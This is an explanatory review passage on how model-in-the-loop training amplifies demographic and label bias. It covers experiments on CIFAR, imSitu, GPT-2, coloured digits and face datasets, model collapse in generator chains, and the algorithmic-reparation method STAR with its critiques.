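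The premise about inputs often fails when the labels are decisions about people. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) studies a similar loop in which college applicants adapt their applications to the previous year's model. The model accepts more of them, the acceptances become training labels, and the next model accepts even more. Under the paper's assumptions, the acceptance rate rises every round even though each model learns its training data perfectly. Learning the data faithfully is therefore not enough to keep a loop stable when people adapt to the model.

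### Object recognition with a skewed class

Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment was the cleanest test of the bound, although it had no demographic groups. They used CIFAR-5m, a set of small synthetic pictures of animals and vehicles, and adjusted it so that half the pictures showed dogs. An accurate classifier supplied the labels that stood in for human ones. Training began with 50,000 pictures, each round added 5,000, and the loop ran for about 90 rounds.

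The share of pictures the model labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of new labels and by 0.3 points when it supplied half. Both increases were well within the bound. Accuracy improved over the same period, by 1.6 and 2.4 points respectively, because the dataset grew tenfold, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the rise in dog labels.

The bound was loose mainly because it keeps δ at its initial value, while a model trained on more data usually reproduces the data's proportions better. To check this explanation, Taori and Hashimoto trained each new model on 50,000 random examples from the growing dataset, so that δ would not be expected to shrink. Bias then grew more and came closer to the bound. In some other variants, including one that started with only 20,000 pictures and took half its new labels from the model, bias fell over time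 because the benefit of more data outweighed the feedback.

### Gender in visual role labelling

The gender experiment used imSitu, a dataset of photographs. For each one, a model must name the activity and the people and objects involved. A photo might show cooking, with a woman as the cook. Zhao and colleagues had reported in 2017 that 67% of the dataset's cooking images had a female label, but that a model trained on the dataset gave a female label to 84% of them.

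Taori and Hashimoto ran the loop for 16 rounds, again with 5,000 new examples per round, and trained an image network from scratch each time. They separately tracked activities whose human labels were 60% to 80% female and activities whose human labels were 20% to 40% female.

| Activities | Model's share of new labels | Female labels in human data | Female labels from first model | Female labels after 16 rounds |
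|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly female | 80% | 70% | about 90% | 97% |
| Mostly female | 50% | 70% | about 90% | 95% |
| Mostly male | 80% or 50% | 31% | already below 31% | below 10% |

In the mostly female activities, most of the increase in the female share came before any feedback. The first model, trained only on human labels, raised the share by about 20 points, and the feedback loop then added five to seven more. The later increase still reduces the number of men a model can recognise. If every person is labelled either male or female, men account for 30% of the human labels. A model that labels only 10% of people as male can recognise at most a third of the men, and one that labels 3% as male can recognise at most a tenth.

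Mostly female activities became more female and mostly male ones became more male, as the 60/40 example would lead us to expect if a model favours the likelier label. This could be completely hidden in an overall count of women, because gains in some activities can offset losses in others. Group shares in a label loop therefore need to be measured within each activity or occupation.

Raising the share of human labels in new data from 20% to 50% lowered the final female share only from 97% to 95%. The bound is too loose to help predict this result. With δ at about 20 points, it allows up to 100 points of amplification with 20% human labels and 40 points with 50%, but a female share of 70% can rise by only 30 points. The bound did correctly indicate that the system might be unstable, and a developer can check this before any feedback begins by estimating δ from the first model. However, that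 estimate is only a lower limit on the true δ, which must cover every possible labelling.

### Text generation

In the third experiment, Taori and Hashimoto split sentences from the Real Toxicity Prompts dataset in two and fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, to complete the first halves. They began with 20,000 examples and added 1,000 human-written and 4,000 model-written completions in each of about 13 rounds. They measured how many completions a classifier labeled toxic and how many quotation marks each completion contained, since repeated quotation marks were a common fault in the output.

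One version of the loop used beam search, which looks for the most probable whole completion. Another used nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the more likely candidates. The third also used beam search, but with a model overfitted to its training data so that it would behave more like a sampler.

| Method | Quotation marks, first → last model | Toxic completions, first → last model |
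|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.5 → 5.7 | 14.5% → 11.5% |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.4 → 0.6 | 14.5% → 14.5% |
| Beam search, overfitted | 0.5 → 0.8 | about 19% → 17% |
| Human text | 0.1 | 23% |

Sampling was much more stable than beam search, which exceeded the bound. With beam search, the first model used 2.4 more quotation marks per completion than people did. Given that starting point, the bound for the thirteenth round is an excess of fewer than five, but the actual excess was 5.6. Taori and Hashimoto had expected that the bound might fail for beam search, because it does not sample and lacks the sampler-like behaviour seen in image classifiers.

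Overfitting removed most of the repetition, but it also lowered a score for how well completions matched their prompts from 0.35 to 0.26 and raised the share of five-word sequences copied from the training data from 11% to 25%. The experiment supports the argument about sampling, but it does not show that sampling would protect women or minorities, because none of these measures concerns a demographic group.

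### Evidence from later models

No published study appears to have tested the bound on a current large model, although several have examined parts of the argument. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) compared output methods in a full-replacement loop by measuring perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts human text less well. After nine rounds, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a small language model, had risen from 13 to 90 when it always chose the most likely next word, but only to 15 when it sampled from its full range of probabilities. GPT-2's perplexity also rose most when it always chose the most likely word, from 29 to 83. Full sampling raised it to 59, which was more than methods that favoured more likely words without always choosing the top one did. With full sampling, a weak model may also be passing on its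 own mistakes.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), which a later section covers, directly tests gender bias in a loop where a newer language model trains on text it has generated. Other studies compare a model with its data only once. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that the base version of OLMo 7B, an open language model, under-represented women in occupations more than its training data did. Versions trained further to follow instructions mentioned women much more often, so the two kinds of model would start a loop with quite different errors.

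Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also favour the gender that is less common in an occupation. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four open models on pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe the person, three of the models almost always avoided mentioning gender. When forced to guess, all four called 88% to 97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. If a developer used those guesses as training labels, the share of hairdressers labelled male would rise, the opposite of what happened to mostly female activities in imSitu. The wording of the labelling question could therefore determine whether gender bias enters the training data, and the majority gender in the original data would not reliably predict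 the direction of that bias.

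## Chains of image classifiers and generators: the fairness feedback loop experiments

When models supply both the images and the labels, errors in both can build up at once. Wyllie and colleagues ran loops of this kind on digits and faces in *Fairness Feedback Loops: Training on Synthetic Data Amplifies Bias*. Their experiments support the subtitle's claim fairly well for classifiers that learn from one another's labels. The evidence that minorities vanish from the images is weaker because it rests mainly on one dataset of celebrity faces, where the group that vanished was men.

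### One name for three effects

Wyllie and colleagues introduce the term "model-induced distribution shift" for any change that earlier models cause in the available data and that later models then learn as the truth. The term covers three effects that researchers had mostly studied separately.

In a fairness feedback loop, predictions become outcomes, which then become labels. *Fairness Feedback Loops* uses a historical example from the 1930s, when the US Home Owners' Loan Corporation made maps that graded neighbourhoods for lending and marked areas with Black or Jewish residents as hazardous. Banks and government agencies probably used the maps to decide who got loans, and the lack of credit deepened segregation and held down Black home ownership. Wyllie and colleagues treat such a map as a classifier, although people drew it by hand.

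Model collapse is the corresponding effect for generators. Disparity amplification occurs when people leave a service that works badly for them, so the next model has less data about them and works even worse for them.

A single name for these effects is useful because they can occur together. For example, one model might generate faces, another might label them, and users might leave because of the result. Wyllie and colleagues warn against taking "model-induced" too literally, because the people who own models and publish or collect data mostly control whether such a loop runs.

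### The loops and the datasets

For each dataset, the researchers first trained three models on real images: a generator (G₀), a label annotator (A) and an attribute classifier. The generator stood in for an endless supply of new pictures, and the other two stood in for human annotators. The researchers then trained a classifier (C) in every generation. In the table, *i* is the generation number.

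| Loop | Source of the images for classifier Cᵢ | Source of its labels |
|---|---|---|
| Label loop | G₀ in every generation | Cᵢ₋₁ |
| Generator chain, fixed annotator | Gᵢ | A |
| Generator chain, inherited labels | Gᵢ | Cᵢ₋₁ |

In both generator chains, Gᵢ learned from images that Gᵢ₋₁ had produced. The first classifier always got its labels from A. The main experiments were full-replacement loops, while further runs on coloured digits mixed real images with the synthetic ones.

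All the generators were variational autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from that list. The researchers made new pictures by giving the decoder random lists. The lists had 20 numbers for the simplest digits and 500 for faces. When several pictures fit the same list, the decoder reduces its error by drawing something close to their average, so the generated pictures tend to be blurry.

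The four datasets differ in difficulty and in how their groups are balanced. The face datasets label people only as "male" or "not male", and "women" below means people labeled "not male".

| Dataset | Favourable label | Groups | Share with favourable label | Generations | Accuracy of label annotator | Accuracy of attribute classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (handwritten digits) | Digit is 5 to 9 | Green 50%, red 50% | 50% | 40 | 93% | 100% |
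| Coloured SVHN (house numbers) | Digit is 0 to 4 | Green 54%, red 46% | 61% | 40 | 85% | 100% |
| CelebA (celebrity faces) | "Attractive" | Women 58%, men 42% | 51% | 5–10 | 82% | 98% |
| FairFace (faces) | "Not male" | Seven races of similar size; 54% under 30 | 47% | 5–10 | 88% | 62% for race, 79% for age |

In coloured MNIST, the colour of the digits is an artificial sensitive attribute. The researchers used green for 70% of the digits with the favourable label and 30% of the others, and red for the rest. As a result, 70% of green digits and 30% of red ones have the favourable label, so a classifier without errors would have a demographic parity difference of 0.40. The researchers also flipped 5% of the digit labels at random. In CelebA, 68% of the women and 28% of the men are labelled "attractive", a subjective judgement with well-documented labelling errors.

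Wyllie and colleagues call the groups "majoritized" and "minoritized" because the words refer to how a system treats a group rather than to the group's size. Green digits and women are the majoritized groups here.

### Results of the label loop

In the label loop, the accuracy of the digit classifiers fell by 10–15% over 40 generations. On coloured SVHN, the demographic parity and equalized odds differences each rose by about 0.2. FairFace classifiers, which predicted whether a face was male, fell from 57% accuracy to chance within ten generations. Their equalized odds difference also rose by about 0.2, and the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups grew by about 0.1.

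Labels can become more biased even when the images never change. Suppose 70% of green coloured MNIST digits and 30% of red ones have the favourable label, and a classifier can't recognise one digit in ten. If it labels those digits by colour, favourable for green and unfavourable for red, it gives the favourable label to 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 = 73% of green digits and 0.9 × 0.30 = 27% of red ones. The demographic parity difference rises from 0.40 to 0.46, and the equalized odds difference from zero to 0.10. The next classifier trains on these labels, which follow colour more closely than the originals, so it is more likely to rely on colour.

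The face experiments give only limited evidence about the effect of repetition. The FairFace label annotator, trained on real photographs, was 88% accurate, while the first classifier in the loop, which had the same design but was trained on generated faces, was only 57% accurate. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore occurred before any classifier labelled images for a successor, and the loop could remove only the remaining seven percentage points above chance. On CelebA, accuracy was close to chance from the start because G₀ produced far too many faces that the annotator labelled unattractive. In the experiments with gender labels in *Data Feedback Loops*, most of the bias was also present in the first model.

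The rise in FairFace's equalized odds difference is still informative, because classifiers that guessed at random would make errors at the same rate for every group. The labels must have come to depend on features that vary with race or age. Some of the measured gap is due to chance, since Wyllie and colleagues report the largest difference between any two groups. If FairFace's test photographs were spread evenly over its 14 combinations of race and age, random variation would produce a gap of almost 0.09. This gap should stay about the same in every generation, so chance can't easily explain an increase of 0.2.

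### Why testing against the previous generation hides the decline

Testing each classifier against its predecessor's labels missed the accumulated bias on coloured digits and also made accuracy look far too good. In the published paper, Wyllie and colleagues summarise the label loop's results on these tests as nearly 100% accuracy and an equalized odds difference of 0. An earlier version said "near-perfect fairness", which is closer to their plots, because even coloured MNIST shows small differences between neighbouring generations. The summary also fits coloured MNIST better than coloured SVHN. Each classifier agreed with its predecessor on roughly 97% to 99% of digits in coloured MNIST, but the plotted agreement falls to about 80% in coloured SVHN.

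Small disagreements can add up to a large loss. Suppose the first classifier has accuracy *a*, and each later one reverses a random fraction *d* of its predecessor's labels. With two classes, the accuracy after *t* more generations is

½ + (*a* − ½)(1 − 2*d*)^*t*

If *a* is 92% and *d* is 1%, each classifier scores 99% when tested against its predecessor, but accuracy on the original labels falls to about 69% after 40 generations. The real decline was smaller, probably because successive classifiers disagreed mostly about the same ambiguous digits, so some labels changed back.

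The demographic parity difference doesn't depend on the predecessor's labels, so a developer could detect a growing gap by measuring it on the same real images each generation. The developer could also keep using one test set with the original labels.

When the generators were also retrained, testing each model against its predecessor still revealed some of the problems. On coloured MNIST, Wyllie and colleagues could see the collapse in the relative accuracy figures around generation 15, and results began to vary more between runs. By then, the generated images were no longer useful for training. But the relative figures understated how unbalanced the classes and groups had become.

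### Results of the generator chains

When each generator was trained on the previous one's images, the images deteriorated much faster than the labels had in the label loop. Wyllie and colleagues consider a chain collapsed once its images no longer help to train a classifier. The table shows results for chains with inherited labels and no real data.

| Dataset | Generation of collapse | Groups in the generated images | Labels in the generated images |
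|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 15 | Stayed near 50:50 | Favourable label rose from 50% to about 80% |
| Coloured SVHN | 5 | Red fell from 46% to at most 40% | Favourable label became more common |
| CelebA | 1–5 | Men fell from 42% to 0% | Mostly "unattractive" |
| FairFace | 1–5 | Reported as balanced | Reported as balanced |

The figure of 40% for red digits in SVHN is an upper limit, because green digits with the favourable label alone made up 60% of the images by generation 40.

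The final images help to explain these differences. Handwritten digits ended up looking like an 8, or like all ten digits overlaid, and house numbers like a 3. Because 8 belongs to the favourable class in coloured MNIST, that class came to dominate, while the balance of colours hardly changed. A chain of generators that average their training images could easily end this way. The average shape can fall into either class, whatever the original proportions were.

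In CelebA, the generated faces converged on women labelled unattractive, who made up 18% of the real photographs. Women labelled attractive made up 40%, men labelled unattractive 30% and men labelled attractive 12%. Simple sharpening of the four categories would have favoured women labelled attractive, the largest group. As with the grey digits that Roos and colleagues lost under strong guidance, a group's appearance can matter more than how common it is.

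The classifiers also became less accurate, with a 15% drop on CelebA. Across the various datasets, late-generation classifiers either performed no better than chance or gave every image the favourable label.

### More accurate but less fair with inherited labels

On both digit datasets, classifiers that inherited labels from earlier classifiers ended up 10 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those that used a fixed annotator, even though the inherited labels passed on earlier mistakes. They were also considerably less fair. On coloured MNIST, their equalized odds difference was about 0.6 higher. Wyllie and colleagues repeated the comparison 25 times for coloured MNIST and 10 times for coloured SVHN, which makes the results more reliable than those from a single chain.

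The paper's explanation is that a sequence of classifiers can adapt as the images change. Each classifier receives images only slightly different from its predecessor's, and it preserves a usable link between images and labels for the next one. The fixed annotator can't adapt, and it eventually assigns nearly all the altered digits to the favourable class. Classifiers trained on its labels end up giving every image the favourable prediction, which reduces the fairness differences to zero.

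The classifiers with inherited labels moved towards a different rule, which gave the favourable label only to green digits. We can calculate from the dataset shares how well each rule would do on the original test data.

| Rule | Accuracy, coloured MNIST | Accuracy, coloured SVHN | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable label for every digit | 50% | 61% | 0 |
| Favourable label for green digits only | 70% | 70% | 1 |

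For coloured MNIST, the second row is the sum of the 35% of digits that are green with the favourable label and the 35% that are red with the unfavourable one. This rule does not use the shape of the digit, but it scores 20 points higher than the first rule on MNIST and 9 points higher on SVHN, close to the observed gaps. The observed fairness gap of 0.6 suggests that many classifiers were moving towards this rule but had not fully reached it.

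If this calculation is right, the higher accuracy and the lower fairness have much the same cause. When the images collapsed, colour survived because it is easy to reproduce, but the shapes of the digits were lost. The classifiers could still use the link between colour and label, which was the bias the researchers had built into the data. On test data without that link, the green-only rule would be right half the time, and most of the advantage of inherited labels would probably disappear.

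### What real data changed

Wyllie and colleagues also varied the amount of real data in the coloured MNIST chain, drawing the real digits at random. With more synthetic data, accuracy fell faster, the favourable class came to dominate more, and the equalized odds difference rose. The balance of colours changed little at any mixture. Accuracy declined somewhat even when every generator trained only on real digits, because each classifier was still trained on labels from the one before it.

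To model disparity amplification, the half-real loops described earlier used quotas to choose real examples. Each quota was the number of times the previous classifier predicted a given label for a given group on some of the original images. Suppose 1,000 test digits include 500 red ones, 150 of which truly have the favourable label. If the classifier gives that label to only 100 red digits, the next real sample of 1,000 will contain 100 red digits with the favourable label and 400 without it.

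In the label loop, this procedure changes the mix of labels within each group but can't make a group smaller, because the classifier's predictions don't alter how many of its members are in the test images. The number of red digits, for example, is still 500. The procedure is therefore an imperfect model of people leaving a service, and it doesn't test what happens when a badly served group leaves altogether. Wyllie and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from the original account of disparity amplification by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018), in which people leave because the model makes more mistakes about them.

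Even with this distortion, the real half of the data helped a great deal. In the coloured MNIST label loop, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of 93% for all 40 generations, and the equalized odds difference stayed at roughly 0.03 or less. When the generators were also retrained, accuracy stayed above about 85%, whereas without real data the images were no longer useful by generation 15. These runs covered only coloured digits, which the models could learn well from the start. Real data might help less on faces, where the first generator was already poor.

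### Whether minority groups disappeared

The most striking result about group shares is the disappearance of men from CelebA, which Wyllie and colleagues describe as the complete erasure of the minoritized group. Men were the smaller group in the dataset, with 42% of the images, and had the "attractive" label less often. They are not underrepresented in society at large, however, and the researchers made women the majoritized group after seeing that collapse favoured women. The experiment shows that a large group can vanish within a few generations, but not that the groups most exposed to discrimination are the most likely to vanish.

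The count of 0% also depends on the attribute classifier, which was 98% accurate on real photographs but was used here on faces from a collapsing generator. The generator may have stopped producing male faces, or the classifier may have stopped recognising them, for instance because blurring had removed beards and sharp jawlines. Human annotators could have distinguished these possibilities, although badly distorted faces may be neither clearly male nor clearly female.

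Another problem is that Wyllie and colleagues chose the favourable class for the digits after observing which class the collapsing generators produced. They called that class "beneficial" and made most of its members green, so the finding that the beneficial class came to dominate is true by definition. Had they called the other class beneficial, the same images would have shown the unfavourable label taking over. In CelebA, they kept "attractive" as the favourable label even though collapse moved away from it. Swapping the names of the two classes does not change the demographic parity or equalized odds differences, so this problem undermines claims about which group benefits but not the measured increases in unfairness.

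Wyllie and colleagues varied the share of green digits in the original data from 50% to 90% and found little effect on the generated images. This was the only test meant to include a small minority, but the plotted minority share never falls below about 47%, even in the run where it should have started at 10%. It isn't clear that the generators were trained on the changed balance, so the result is weak evidence about small groups.

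FairFace should have been the best test of bias arising in balanced data, but its group counts are unreliable because the race classifier was only 62% accurate overall. It was right about 80% of the time for white faces and about 45% for each of the other groups. Wyllie and colleagues say in their main text that the generated images kept their group balance while their quality declined. Elsewhere they say that the generators produced too few non-white faces, and they plot the largest racial category at shares between roughly 30% and 80%, whereas seven equal groups would have 14% each. The classifier is too inaccurate to confirm either statement. The fairness differences are more reliable because Wyllie and colleagues measured them on real photographs from the dataset.

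### How much carries over to current generators

Wyllie and colleagues deliberately studied a severe case, in which all the synthetic data come from the latest model. They did not adjust the generators' training settings as the data changed, and they suggest that unsuitable settings may explain why each new dataset was harder to learn in two of the four chains. Their face generators were poor even before the loop began. Better generators could behave differently in the first generation, collapse at a different speed and produce different images after collapsing.

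The first generation is the easiest to compare. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained several newer generators on CelebA without a feedback loop. They used the same classifier to count attributes in real photographs and in 10,000 generated faces. With a large diffusion model, the average shift was at least 0.7 percentage points for attributes that divide people fairly cleanly, such as sex or wearing glasses, and at least 3.3 points for attributes that form a continuum, such as "attractive" and "young".

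Part of this contrast comes from how many faces score near the classifier's boundary. If scores for attractiveness follow a bell curve with the boundary in the middle, shifting every score by a tenth of a standard deviation moves about 4% of faces across the boundary. If scores for sex form two separate clusters with hardly any faces in between, the same shift changes almost no labels. Attractiveness is therefore an unreliable attribute for measuring drift, since a slight change in image style can look like a change in who is depicted.

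If a generator lowered the share of men in CelebA by 0.7 percentage points in every generation, that share would fall from 42% to 35% after ten generations. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the complete disappearance in Wyllie and colleagues' chain. The calculation assumes that the change has the same size and direction each time, which a single round of training can't establish.

Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts with a small diffusion model and with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns by trying to fool a second network that looks for fakes. BigGAN's images scored almost as well for overall quality as those of the large diffusion model, so good quality did not guarantee accurate group shares. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) had found the opposite pattern, with their diffusion models changing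 the balance of attributes more than GANs did. Newer designs therefore do not always preserve group shares better, and the size of the model and of its training set seems to matter as well as the design.

Rapid collapse, at least, also occurs in diffusion models. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own images, starting each round from the same base model. They used four small datasets, one of them from CelebA. Quality began to decline in the third round, and two or three rounds later the images were unrecognisable. With 90% real images in every round, the decline was among the slowest, but a standard measure of image error still doubled within six rounds. A larger model, Stable Diffusion XL, also deteriorated. *Nepotistically Trained Generative-AI Models Collapse* (2023)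 reports that Stable Diffusion's images were highly distorted by the fifth round at every mixture of real and generated faces, while repeated training on real faces alone did no damage.

How Yoon and colleagues' images degraded depended on the strength of guidance. With weak guidance, they became blurrier with each generation, as a variational autoencoder's images do. With strong guidance, their colours became saturated and repetitive patterns spread across them. The best setting for photographs, 1.5, was far below the commonly used 7.5. If blurring helped to turn CelebA's faces into women, or merely made the attribute classifier count them as women, a loop with strong guidance might give a different result. Yoon and colleagues measured image quality and variety but not the shares of demographic groups, so we can't tell from their experiments whether it would.

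Current generators also start with different biases. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* compared neutral faces from eight text-to-image models with the world's population. Four models produced too many men, two produced more than 80% women, and two were roughly balanced. In six, more than 80% of the faces appeared to be 20 to 39 years old, and all eight produced too few older adults. A loop that exaggerated these imbalances would remove women from the output of some models and men from that of others, but it could remove older people from the output of all eight.

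## Algorithmic reparation: selecting synthetic data to restore lost groups

If a training loop removes a group from the data, a developer can try to bring it back by choosing which synthetic examples the next model learns from. Wyllie and colleagues tested this on their chains of digit and face models. They took the aim from *Algorithmic Reparation* (Davis, Williams and Yang, 2021), which proposes designing, changing or withdrawing algorithms to redress past harm to marginalised groups, rather than to equalise error rates. The proposal goes far beyond choosing data, and parts of the experiment conflict with it.

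### The argument for reparation

Researchers in fair machine learning look for mathematical ways to make models treat groups fairly. Davis and colleagues think the field rests on "algorithmic idealism", the belief that society already rewards merit and that better data and statistics would let algorithms do the same. They criticise three approaches.

Anti-classification removes sensitive attributes, and anything that reveals them, from a model's inputs. Amazon used this approach in a recruitment tool it developed in 2014, but trained the tool on ten years of employment data from a mostly male workforce. The tool gave women lower scores, for instance if they had attended a women's college. Amazon tried to correct this, but the tool kept using other signs of gender, and the company eventually retired it.

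Classification parity, which includes demographic parity and equalized odds, makes error rates or rates of positive predictions equal across groups. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Davis and colleagues argue that equal error rates would not have made the tool fair, because a prison sentence does more damage to families and communities that have already lost many people to prison.

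A calibrated risk score corresponds to the same chance of reoffending in every group. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, defended the tool on this basis. Davis and colleagues reply that recorded reoffending rates partly reflect where the police make arrests, so a model can be well calibrated and still reproduce the effects of unequal policing. If its predictions also influence who goes to prison, the next model learns from the consequences, much as in a label loop.

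Intersectionality adds the idea that disadvantages interact. The theory began in law, as a response to rules that overlooked people in several disadvantaged groups at once, such as Black women. A company could hire many white women and Black men but hardly any Black women, and separate figures for sex and race might not reveal the problem.

Davis and colleagues conclude that justice may require unequal allocation. A reparative hiring tool could give extra weight to women, transgender and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for race, age and disability. A reparative sentencing tool could require stronger evidence before classing a Black defendant as high risk. They would rather do without a tool that can't serve such ends. They cite the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group whose audits led companies to improve facial recognition for dark-skinned women. The group also joined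 others in opposing any police use of the technology.

*The Injustice of Fairness* (Davis and Williams, 2026) extends the argument from machine learning to algorithmic ethics in general, with applications in law, housing, health care and education. The book treats algorithms as starting points for wider social change. Davis says this choice is partly strategic in *Algorithmic reparation*, an essay she wrote between the paper and the book. She argues that sweeping political demands for reparation may fail because people find them too ambitious, whereas algorithms already operate in most of the institutions where inequality persists. She also expects that technical changes will often be a minor part of any remedy.

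### Objections to the idea

Courts normally award reparations when someone can identify the wrongdoer, the victim and the link between them. Some political theorists therefore doubt that the term fits injustices with no single culprit. Davis and colleagues accept the difficulty but think the legal concept is too narrow, since institutions, policies and everyday habits cause much of the harm. This is a good reason to offer redress without proof of individual guilt, but it leaves open who should bear the burden. In the hiring example, it falls on the applicants who lose a place, and they may have had no part in the original harm.

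Reparation for whole groups can also miss the people who need it most. Giving extra weight to women, for example, would help a wealthy woman compete against a poor man. Davis and colleagues expect a backlash like the one against affirmative action and attribute such resistance to a mistaken belief in meritocracy. That explanation doesn't address the objection of someone who agrees that society is unjust but thinks help should depend on individual need. Intersectionality is a better response to that objection, because categories that combine sex with race, class or disability should match need more closely. But each added attribute multiplies the number of categories and leaves fewer examples in each, which caused serious problems in the FairFace experiments.

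Laws can also forbid organisations to collect sensitive attributes or to consider them in employment, lending, admissions and sentencing. Davis and colleagues note this obstacle and want those laws to change. It may be smaller for a developer who only balances a set of training images.

Davis also argues that the pursuit of fairness isn't working, because bias persists despite years of research and millions of dollars in grants. But bias could have been worse without that research, and its persistence isn't evidence that reparation would do better. She describes fairness in computing as erasing socially relevant differences. That fits Amazon's tool, but not methods that equalise error rates, because developers need to know who belongs to which group to use them.

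Even supporters disagree about the goal. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, finds the reparative approach compelling but notes that philosophers dispute what "reparations" means. It might mean compensating for past wrongs or building a more just world, and Davis's essay appeals to both. The choice would affect a training set, because a target meant to compensate for harm would depend on who suffered it and how much, while a target meant to build a better society would depend on what people want that society to look like.

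### How STAR fills a training batch

Wyllie and colleagues simulate reparation with an algorithm called STAR (stratified sampling for algorithmic reparation). A model learns from small batches of examples, adjusting its weights after each batch. STAR controls the mix of groups and labels in every batch.

Selection does not automatically protect groups. For example, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly training a model on only the outputs people prefer maximises the expected preference score but eliminates its variance. STAR instead selects for balance. *Statistical Equity* (2020) describes an earlier method that also tried to compensate for historical bias over repeated rounds, but it changed the training objective rather than the choice of data.

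STAR works in five steps:

1. Draw a pool of *b* + *r* examples from the previous generator or the original dataset. Here *b* is the batch size and *r* is the "reparation budget", a limit on extra examples that represents the cost of the intervention.
2. Assign each example a group, using the attribute classifier, and a label, using either the previous classifier or the fixed annotator.
3. Divide the batch into equal quotas, one for each combination of group and label. With two groups and two labels, each quota is *b*/4.
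4. Fill each quota from the pool as far as possible.
5. Fill any remaining places at random, then train the model on the batch.

Quotas for each combination matter because data can be balanced on each variable separately and still be biased. In coloured MNIST, colours and labels are each already split evenly, so balancing them separately would change nothing, and green digits would still have the favourable label far more often than red ones. Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021) warn in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* that synthetic census records could likewise look fair by race and by gender but remain very unequal for combinations of the two.

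CelebA's original shares show how much STAR can achieve in one batch. Suppose the batch size is 100, the budget is 25 and every annotation is correct. The pool then contains 125 faces, and each of the four quotas is 25. The table gives average counts.

| Category | Original share | Faces in the pool | Placed by quota | Final batch, new random draws | Final batch, leftovers from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
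| Women labelled attractive | 39.6% | 49.5 | 25 | 29.9 | 33.1 |
| Women labelled unattractive | 18.4% | 23.0 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 23.0 |
| Men labelled attractive | 11.7% | 14.6 | 14.6 | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Men labelled unattractive | 30.2% | 37.8 | 25 | 28.7 | 29.2 |

The quotas fill about 88 places, which leaves 12 to fill at random. The table has two final columns because Wyllie and colleagues describe this step in two ways. In their algorithm listing, STAR draws new examples from the generator, which raises the share of men labelled attractive from about 12% to 16%. In their prose, it takes the extra examples from the rest of the pool. The share then rises only to about 15%, because STAR has already used every man labelled attractive in the pool.

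To fill all four quotas in one batch, STAR would need a pool of about 214 faces. But a small budget can be enough if the gains accumulate over generations. If each generator trained on STAR batches and reproduced their shares exactly, the share of men labelled attractive would rise to 16%, 21% and 25% over three generations. Using leftovers from the pool, reaching 25% would take four generations. Wyllie and colleagues therefore chose the smallest budget at which the number of places filled at random declined over the generations, which was 25% of the batch for most datasets and 33% for coloured SVHN.

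STAR can fail if the generator shrinks a category faster than STAR restores it. By the same arithmetic, when one category has almost vanished and the other three are plentiful, a 25% budget multiplies the rare category's share by about 1.25 if STAR uses leftovers, or 1.5 if it makes new draws. If the generator halved that share each generation, the category would still disappear, but more slowly. STAR also cannot raise a share that has already reached zero.

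### Results in the label loop

The generator never changes in the label loop, so STAR can only rebalance the classifiers' batches. This rebalancing reduced the demographic parity and equalized odds differences on three of the four datasets, and results usually varied less between runs. Accuracy rose on coloured MNIST and CelebA but fell on coloured SVHN. On CelebA, the higher accuracy is some evidence that the classifiers did not become fairer merely by guessing, although they remained far less accurate than the annotator Wyllie and colleagues trained on real photographs.

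Wyllie and colleagues give conflicting accounts of the FairFace results. They write in their main text that STAR did not improve fairness, but report smaller fairness differences and lower accuracy in the caption to their plots. Without STAR, the classifiers labeled most faces as older white men. STAR increased the representation of young white women, but large racial disparities remained.

The improvement on coloured MNIST was also modest. STAR's first batch would reduce the gap in favourable-label rates between green and red digits from 0.40 to about 0.18, but the classifiers' demographic parity difference on test data fell only to about 0.3 even after many generations. This is probably because a classifier that recognises a digit from its shape will label it correctly whatever the mix of the batch, so rebalancing mainly affects ambiguous digits.

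After generation 15, the equalized odds difference on coloured MNIST began to rise while the demographic parity difference kept falling. A simple example shows why the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a test set has 100 green digits, 70 of them with favourable labels, and 100 red digits, 30 of them with favourable labels.

| Classifier | Green digits given the favourable label | Red digits given the favourable label | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
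|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 70 | 30 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Partly equalised | 65 | 35 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Fully equalised | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.29 |

To equalise the totals, the classifier must withhold the favourable label from 20 of the 70 green digits that should have it and give it to 20 of the 70 red digits that should not. Both error rates are 20/70, or 0.29.

A higher equalized odds difference may be acceptable when the recorded labels are themselves biased. But a digit's shape determines its correct label, so classifying a red 3 as a 7 is an error. Experiments on coloured digits therefore can't establish whether redress justifies accepting a conflict between the two measures, though they can show how the measures conflict.

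### Results when the generators are also retrained

When the generators change too, STAR can rebalance either the classifiers' batches or the generators' batches. Rebalancing the generators' batches preserved the balance of groups and labels better on all four datasets. Rebalancing the classifiers' batches gave inconsistent results and overall did no better than no intervention. It can't stop the next generator from learning from a skewed or degraded set of images, which would explain this result.

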